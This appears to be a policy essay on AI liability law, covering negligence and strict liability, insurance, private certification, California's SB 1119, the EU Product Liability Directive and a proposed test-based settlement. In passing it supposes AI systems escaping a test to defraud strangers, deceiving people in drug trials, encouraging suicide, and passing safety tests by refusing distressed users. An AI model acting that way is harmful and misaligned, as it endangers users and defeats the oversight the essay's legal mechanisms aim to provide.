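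Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's view that negligence law can't hold a developer liable when its system is dangerous in ways nobody knows how to prevent. Courts have held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug too harmful for anyone to take, and they could treat releasing a dangerous model the same way. He found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have argued instead that they took reasonable precautions.

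Negligence law mostly covers physical injury and property damage, so a customer defrauded by a badly built AI sales agent might have no claim against the developer. A child who suffers severe distress, but no physical injury, after sexual conversations with a chatbot might not have one either. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should widen the duty of care to require developers to guard against releasing systems whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them.

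Proving carelessness is expensive, which discourages some victims from suing and lowers what others can get in a settlement. His other proposal is a "behavioral malfunction" rule, under which a plaintiff who showed that a chatbot had encouraged a user to commit suicide could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the company would have to prove that it had been careful.

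This rule addresses a problem that has probably weakened deterrence in medicine, where few injured patients sue. Developers would also know fairly clearly which behavior to prevent. Frakes and Jena found signs that medical care improved when states raised the legal standard, so a clear rule might do more than larger awards.

If plaintiffs didn't have to prove carelessness, lawsuits could also reveal less. Plaintiffs who have to prove it search company files, and what they find can lead to bad publicity or a product recall. Ramakrishnan takes this concern seriously but thinks it is unfair to make a victim with a strong claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public. He adds that plaintiffs who want punitive damages still have reason to search. The Raine family, for example, alleges that OpenAI rushed its model to market over the objections of safety researchers. If a case settles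 early, though, the public may never see the evidence.

Ramakrishnan worries most that liability can discourage testing, because a developer that tests for a danger and finds it has created evidence that a plaintiff can use. This problem applies to every liability rule. He suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate and disclose harms, or that don't hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable if the company had no such evaluators. The Gujarat experiment supports his call for independent evaluators. Personal liability is harder to make effective because companies often cover their managers' fines, so a legislature would probably have to forbid companies from doing so.

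### Liability until regulation arrives

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe and colleagues, including Ramakrishnan, describe lawsuits as a stopgap until governments regulate AI and a useful backup afterward. They think courts can adapt to new technology case by case while a regulator is still updating its rules. Companies may also find it harder to influence dozens of courts than one agency.

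Regulation would make lawsuits more effective, because courts treat a breach of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, but they normally don't treat compliance as a complete defense. The three authors are wary of laws that would make it one, since a company that is safe from lawsuits once it meets the rules has less reason to do more. They also argue that if each developer relies on its own estimate of the danger, the boldest releases will tend to come from the developers that most underestimate it, a problem no payout can solve in advance.

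The record supports using lawsuits to fill gaps in regulation more than it supports relying mainly on them. Regulators had the most power over Boeing and Tesla because they could ground an aircraft or press for a recall. But some lawsuits have also helped bring about the regulation that was supposed to replace them. Garcia and Adam Raine's father both testified to the Senate after suing, and California has since named a chatbot law after Adam.

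In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that detailed rules might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he thought they were appearing, and he called for regulators or independent experts to have the power to check developers' work before harm occurs.

### Private certifiers in place of some lawsuits

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) accepts that lawsuits have a place when people use AI in the wider economy, but thinks they are a poor way to govern the development of the most capable models. He mainly objects to making developers pay when customers misuse a model. He sees AI as a platform like the phone network, and nobody can sue a phone company because a swindler used its lines. Negligence law also depends on which harms a company could foresee, and almost any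 human misdeed is a foreseeable use of a system that can do most intellectual work.

Ball also has practical objections. Juries award very different sums for similar injuries, and lawyers prefer to sue the company with the most money even if another company is more to blame. By the estimates he cites, only about half of what defendants pay in injury suits reaches the victims, compared with 85 percent in the US compensation program for vaccine injuries. Most cases settle, so they produce few precedents to guide the next developer.

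Under Ball's alternative, a government commission would license several private organizations to set safety and security standards. A developer could choose one of these organizations, submit to yearly audits and receive protection from suits over other people's misuse of its models. It would lose that protection if it broke the standards or was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If an organization ignored violations, the commission could revoke its license, and every developer it had certified would lose protection.

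The proposal could give companies the clear standards and regular checks that paper mills had and that AI companies mostly lack. But a developer that chooses its own certifier is in much the same position as the Gujarat plants that hired their own auditors, who often reported illegal pollution as legal. The threat of losing their licenses might stop certifiers from misreporting, but carrying it out would also punish careful developers. So a commission might well hesitate, just as US prosecutors rarely penalized companies for breaching their agreements.

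The protection would also not settle many of the current lawsuits. Ball would still let people sue over a model that escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers, because no customer misused it. A chatbot that encourages suicide is harder to classify, because the company could call a teenager's conversation misuse, while the family would call the chatbot's replies a malfunction.

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, Ball also explores replacing many lawsuits with contracts that AI systems would negotiate for developers and their business customers. A florist might get generous protection against losses, and a hospital much less. This could work for companies that understand what they are signing, but it is less suitable for bystanders, who have signed nothing, even if the contracts set aside money for them.

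### Harm too large to pay for

Catastrophes are the hardest case for every version of liability. The paper mills learned what a violation could cost by watching regulators fine nearby mills, but no developer has yet paid for an AI catastrophe. If one happens, the damages could exceed everything the developer owns.

Ramakrishnan gives an example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose system could cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three sets of precautions. In the table, the cost to the developer is the price of the precautions plus the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by $5 billion, the most it can lose. The cost to society is calculated the same way, but with the full $200 billion.

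| Precautions | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Cost to the company under strict liability | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2 percent | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1 percent | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5 percent | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1 percent | $205 million | $400 million |

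Society is best off with the comprehensive precautions, but under strict liability the company chooses the basic ones. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives it a better incentive, because a careful company may owe nothing. His figures support this only in part. If courts require the advanced precautions, the company will spend $50 million on them, since taking the basic ones and risking bankruptcy would cost it $60 million. But if courts require the comprehensive precautions, complying would cost $200 million, so the company will choose the basic ones, leaving society less safe than under the more lenient standard.

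Weil's answer, punitive damages for near misses, depends on an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, which nobody has the data to settle. If the jury in his drug-trial example put that probability at 0.02 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is a fair point against regulators who claim more certainty than they have. But a regulator can require a sensible precaution without knowing whether the risk is 0.2 or 0.02 percent, while the size of the award depends entirely on that estimate.

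Weil also concedes that the cheapest way to avoid small accidents may do little to prevent large ones. A developer might train its system not to deceive people in drug trials and leave it just as likely to deceive them elsewhere. A court could limit the damages to cases where the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have reduced the larger risk, but it would need expert evidence to identify those cases. Large awards for near misses also give developers more reason to hide them.

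A huge award can also make a company less careful. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing a judgment it can't pay may "gamble for resurrection", taking further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. If the gamble fails, the owners lose little more, because the company was already bankrupt. In Hyperdimensional, Ball adds that managers tend to avoid thinking about extreme risks rather than spend money on them. For harms on this scale, the case for checking precautions before release is much stronger than for any payment rule.

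### When insurance makes companies safer

Insurance can turn a remote chance of ruin into an annual premium. In Ramakrishnan's example, the developer must carry insurance, and the insurer knows exactly how much each set of precautions reduces the risk. The developer would then choose the comprehensive precautions once it had about $32.5 billion of cover on top of its own $5 billion. At that point, moving from advanced to comprehensive precautions would save it $150 million in premiums and expected losses, equal to the added cost of the precautions. The cover can be far less than the full $200 billion, although $32.5 billion is still an enormous policy.

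Real insurers don't know the risk that precisely, and insurance can also weaken the incentive to take care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out when the benefits outweigh this drawback. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in the answer, but he gives examples of insurers that failed to make their customers safer.

Trout argues that if a company would take proper care without insurance, insuring it can only make it more careless. Insurers can help most when a company has reasons to take too little care, for example because it couldn't pay for a disaster, expects a government bailout, is racing its competitors or has overconfident founders. Trout considers all of these more worrying for catastrophes than for ordinary product accidents, where customers can also punish a company by leaving.

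Insurers can encourage AI companies to reduce harm by charging safer companies less, making policyholders bear part of each loss, inspecting them, refusing to cover dangerous practices and paying for safety research. But insurers competing for customers may charge too little or accept paperwork as proof of safety. Some insurers have encouraged customers to hide information that could be used in a lawsuit.

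Legal costs seem to have changed employers' behavior more than doctors', partly because doctors' premiums normally stay the same after a claim. An insurer that charged every chatbot company the same premium would repeat the mistake made with doctors.

Trout recommends a narrow requirement that the leading AI developers insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialized insurer that they own together. Each would then have a reason to watch the others, because one developer's disaster would cost them all. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurance company of its own, since the developer would still bear the risk. The plan's weakness is that developers who own their insurer might agree to be lenient with one another. Van der Merwe and colleagues also note that insurers may refuse to cover such large and uncertain risks. Trout's analysis gives less reason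 to expect insurance to help with harm to individual chatbot users, which is closer to an ordinary product accident.

### California's law on companion chatbots

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), a 2025 California law already required companion chatbot companies to have procedures for responding to users who talk about suicide, remind minors to take breaks, and keep chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors.

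On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much broader law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires safety plans, Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the company must alert the child's parents and could face liability if it fails to act. OpenAI supported the law.

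The law also changes what a company gains by not knowing its users' ages. It requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). A company that doesn't check ages will therefore have to restrict adults too, which could cost it far more than losing some teenage users.

Companies will also have to look for problems before anyone sues. A June 2026 version of the bill, summarized by CalMatters, required them from July 2027 to document the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and to submit to independent audits. This addresses Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages testing, because a company can no longer protect itself by not looking for risks. A plaintiff could also use a missing or careless assessment as evidence of negligence.

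How well this works will depend on how often companies must assess risks and who can see the audits. GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, a September summary of the bill, describes the risk assessments as annual. If the law requires only one a year, a company could assess its chatbot in January and release a much riskier version in February. GovBuddy also reports that the audits will be confidential, so parents won't be able to use them to compare products and other companies won't be able to learn from them.

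If the duty to alert parents applies only when a chatbot detects a threat, a company can reduce the number of alerts it owes by detecting fewer threats. Auditors would need to measure how many threats the chatbot misses, as Common Sense Media did with ChatGPT.

### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and each member country has to write it into national law. Victims don't have to prove that the maker was careless, but they must show that the product was defective and caused their injury. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and some lost data.

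The directive doesn't order companies to test or repair anything, so it is still mainly a rule about payment, but it makes payment more likely. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. This last presumption is close to the malfunction rule that Ramakrishnan wants American courts to adopt, so Europe's experience may show whether such a rule works.

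Two other provisions matter especially for AI. The first makes a company responsible for defects in its later updates, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety, as long as the product is under its control. A chatbot company therefore can't rely on arguing that the system was safe when it was released. The second prevents a company from using its terms of service to escape liability to injured users.

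The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as money lost because of bad advice, or free, open-source software that people supply outside a business. In many cases, a company can also defend itself by showing that scientific knowledge at the time wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Developers of the newest models could use that defense often, and it reduces their incentive to find new dangers. Weil sees that incentive as the main advantage of strict liability.

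### A settlement that pays for a measured change

Laws take years to pass and may miss the fault behind a particular injury, so settlements will still matter. A settlement is most likely to change a product if the company stands to lose money when the harmful behavior continues. Suppose a state sues a company because its chatbot gives harmful replies in 1 percent of conversations about suicide. A consent judgment could combine five terms:

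| Term | Example | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $60 million to victims now, and $40 million into an account that the court controls | A company that pays once and carries on |
| Measured condition | Harmful replies in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations about suicide | A new feature that doesn't reduce the harm |
| Independent monitor | The court assigns a qualified testing group at random and pays it from a separate fund that the company finances | A tester who wants the company's approval |
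| Public results | The number of tests and failures for each version of the chatbot | Failures that nobody outside can see |
| Successor clause | The same terms bind anyone who buys the chatbot | A sale that ends the protections |

The company would get its $40 million deposit back if it met the target and kept meeting it, so it would gain from repairing the chatbot whenever the repair cost less than that. But if it had an even chance of passing the test without a real repair, the deposit would give it only a $20 million incentive to make one, so the quality of the test matters as much as the size of the deposit.

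The test must also be large enough to be fair to the company. If 3,000 independent conversations produce no harmful replies, the court can be 95 percent confident that the rate of harmful replies is below one in 1,000. But a chatbot with a rate of one in 2,000 would fail this test more than three times in four. A test of about 19,500 conversations that allows up to 12 harmful replies would give the court the same confidence, and the same chatbot would pass about four times in five. Testers should also count how often the chatbot refuses harmless requests for help, so that the company can't pass by having it refuse to talk to distressed users.

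The successor clause would have prevented much of the uncertainty over Character.AI's sale. In a bankruptcy, it may not be enough by itself, because courts can sell a company's assets free of many earlier obligations. The state should also ask the judge to write the terms into the order approving the sale.

Meta's settlement over housing ads, which included numerical targets and an outside reviewer, comes closest to this design. But Meta paid the reviewer directly, and the settlement's small penalty did not depend on the results. The complete combination is untested, and some of its parts could work less well together than they did separately.

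### Objections to the combined settlement

Companies will object to the cost. If each conversation cost $20 to run and grade, a test of 19,500 conversations would cost $390,000. OpenAI could easily afford that, but it could be a serious burden for a start-up, especially if the test had to be repeated with every update. A judge could require the full test once a year and a much smaller one after each update. Even that may cost a small company with a dangerous product more than the product earns, in which case withdrawing it may be the right result.

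A court order that requires a specific design, such as a particular filter, may also force the company to keep it after engineers find something better. Setting a target for the chatbot's behavior instead avoids this problem, but the target can become outdated as people use chatbots in new ways. The judgment should let either side ask for a new target and let the company release an urgent safety fix before testing it.

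Ball doubts that judges and juries with no particular expertise should write standards for AI. In this design, the judge doesn't have to choose the engineering, but someone still has to decide which replies count as harmful. The parties could have psychiatrists agree on this before testing begins, as Common Sense Media did for its prompts. Psychiatrists will disagree about some replies, and the company will contest the close ones when $40 million depends on them. These disputes are a reason to limit the design to serious and fairly recognizable failures, which would exclude something as hard to define as emotional dependence.

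Trade secrets are a weaker objection to publishing test results, because the public needs to know how many tests a chatbot failed, but not how the model works. The testers should keep their exact prompts secret, since the company could otherwise train the chatbot to pass. Because outsiders then can't check the prompts, a second testing group should repeat some of the tests.

The most serious objection is that fewer companies would settle. A company that expects a trial to cost it $110 million in damages and legal fees would accept any settlement that costs less. If the settlement also requires a repair and testing that cost $30 million, the company would pay victims at most $80 million, rather than up to $110 million. Victims would in effect be paying for a safer product that mostly benefits other people. Public test results could also help the next plaintiff, which gives the company another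 reason to go to trial or insist on secrecy.

A state attorney general is therefore better placed than a grieving family to demand these terms, because protecting future users is part of the job. States could also seek these terms in addition to whatever families receive in their own suits. Courts could make settlement less risky for companies by limiting how other plaintiffs use the test results. American evidence rules already prevent plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove earlier negligence, but that protection may not cover an outside tester's reports. Extending it would make companies more willing to accept public testing, but it would also make some later victims' cases harder to prove.
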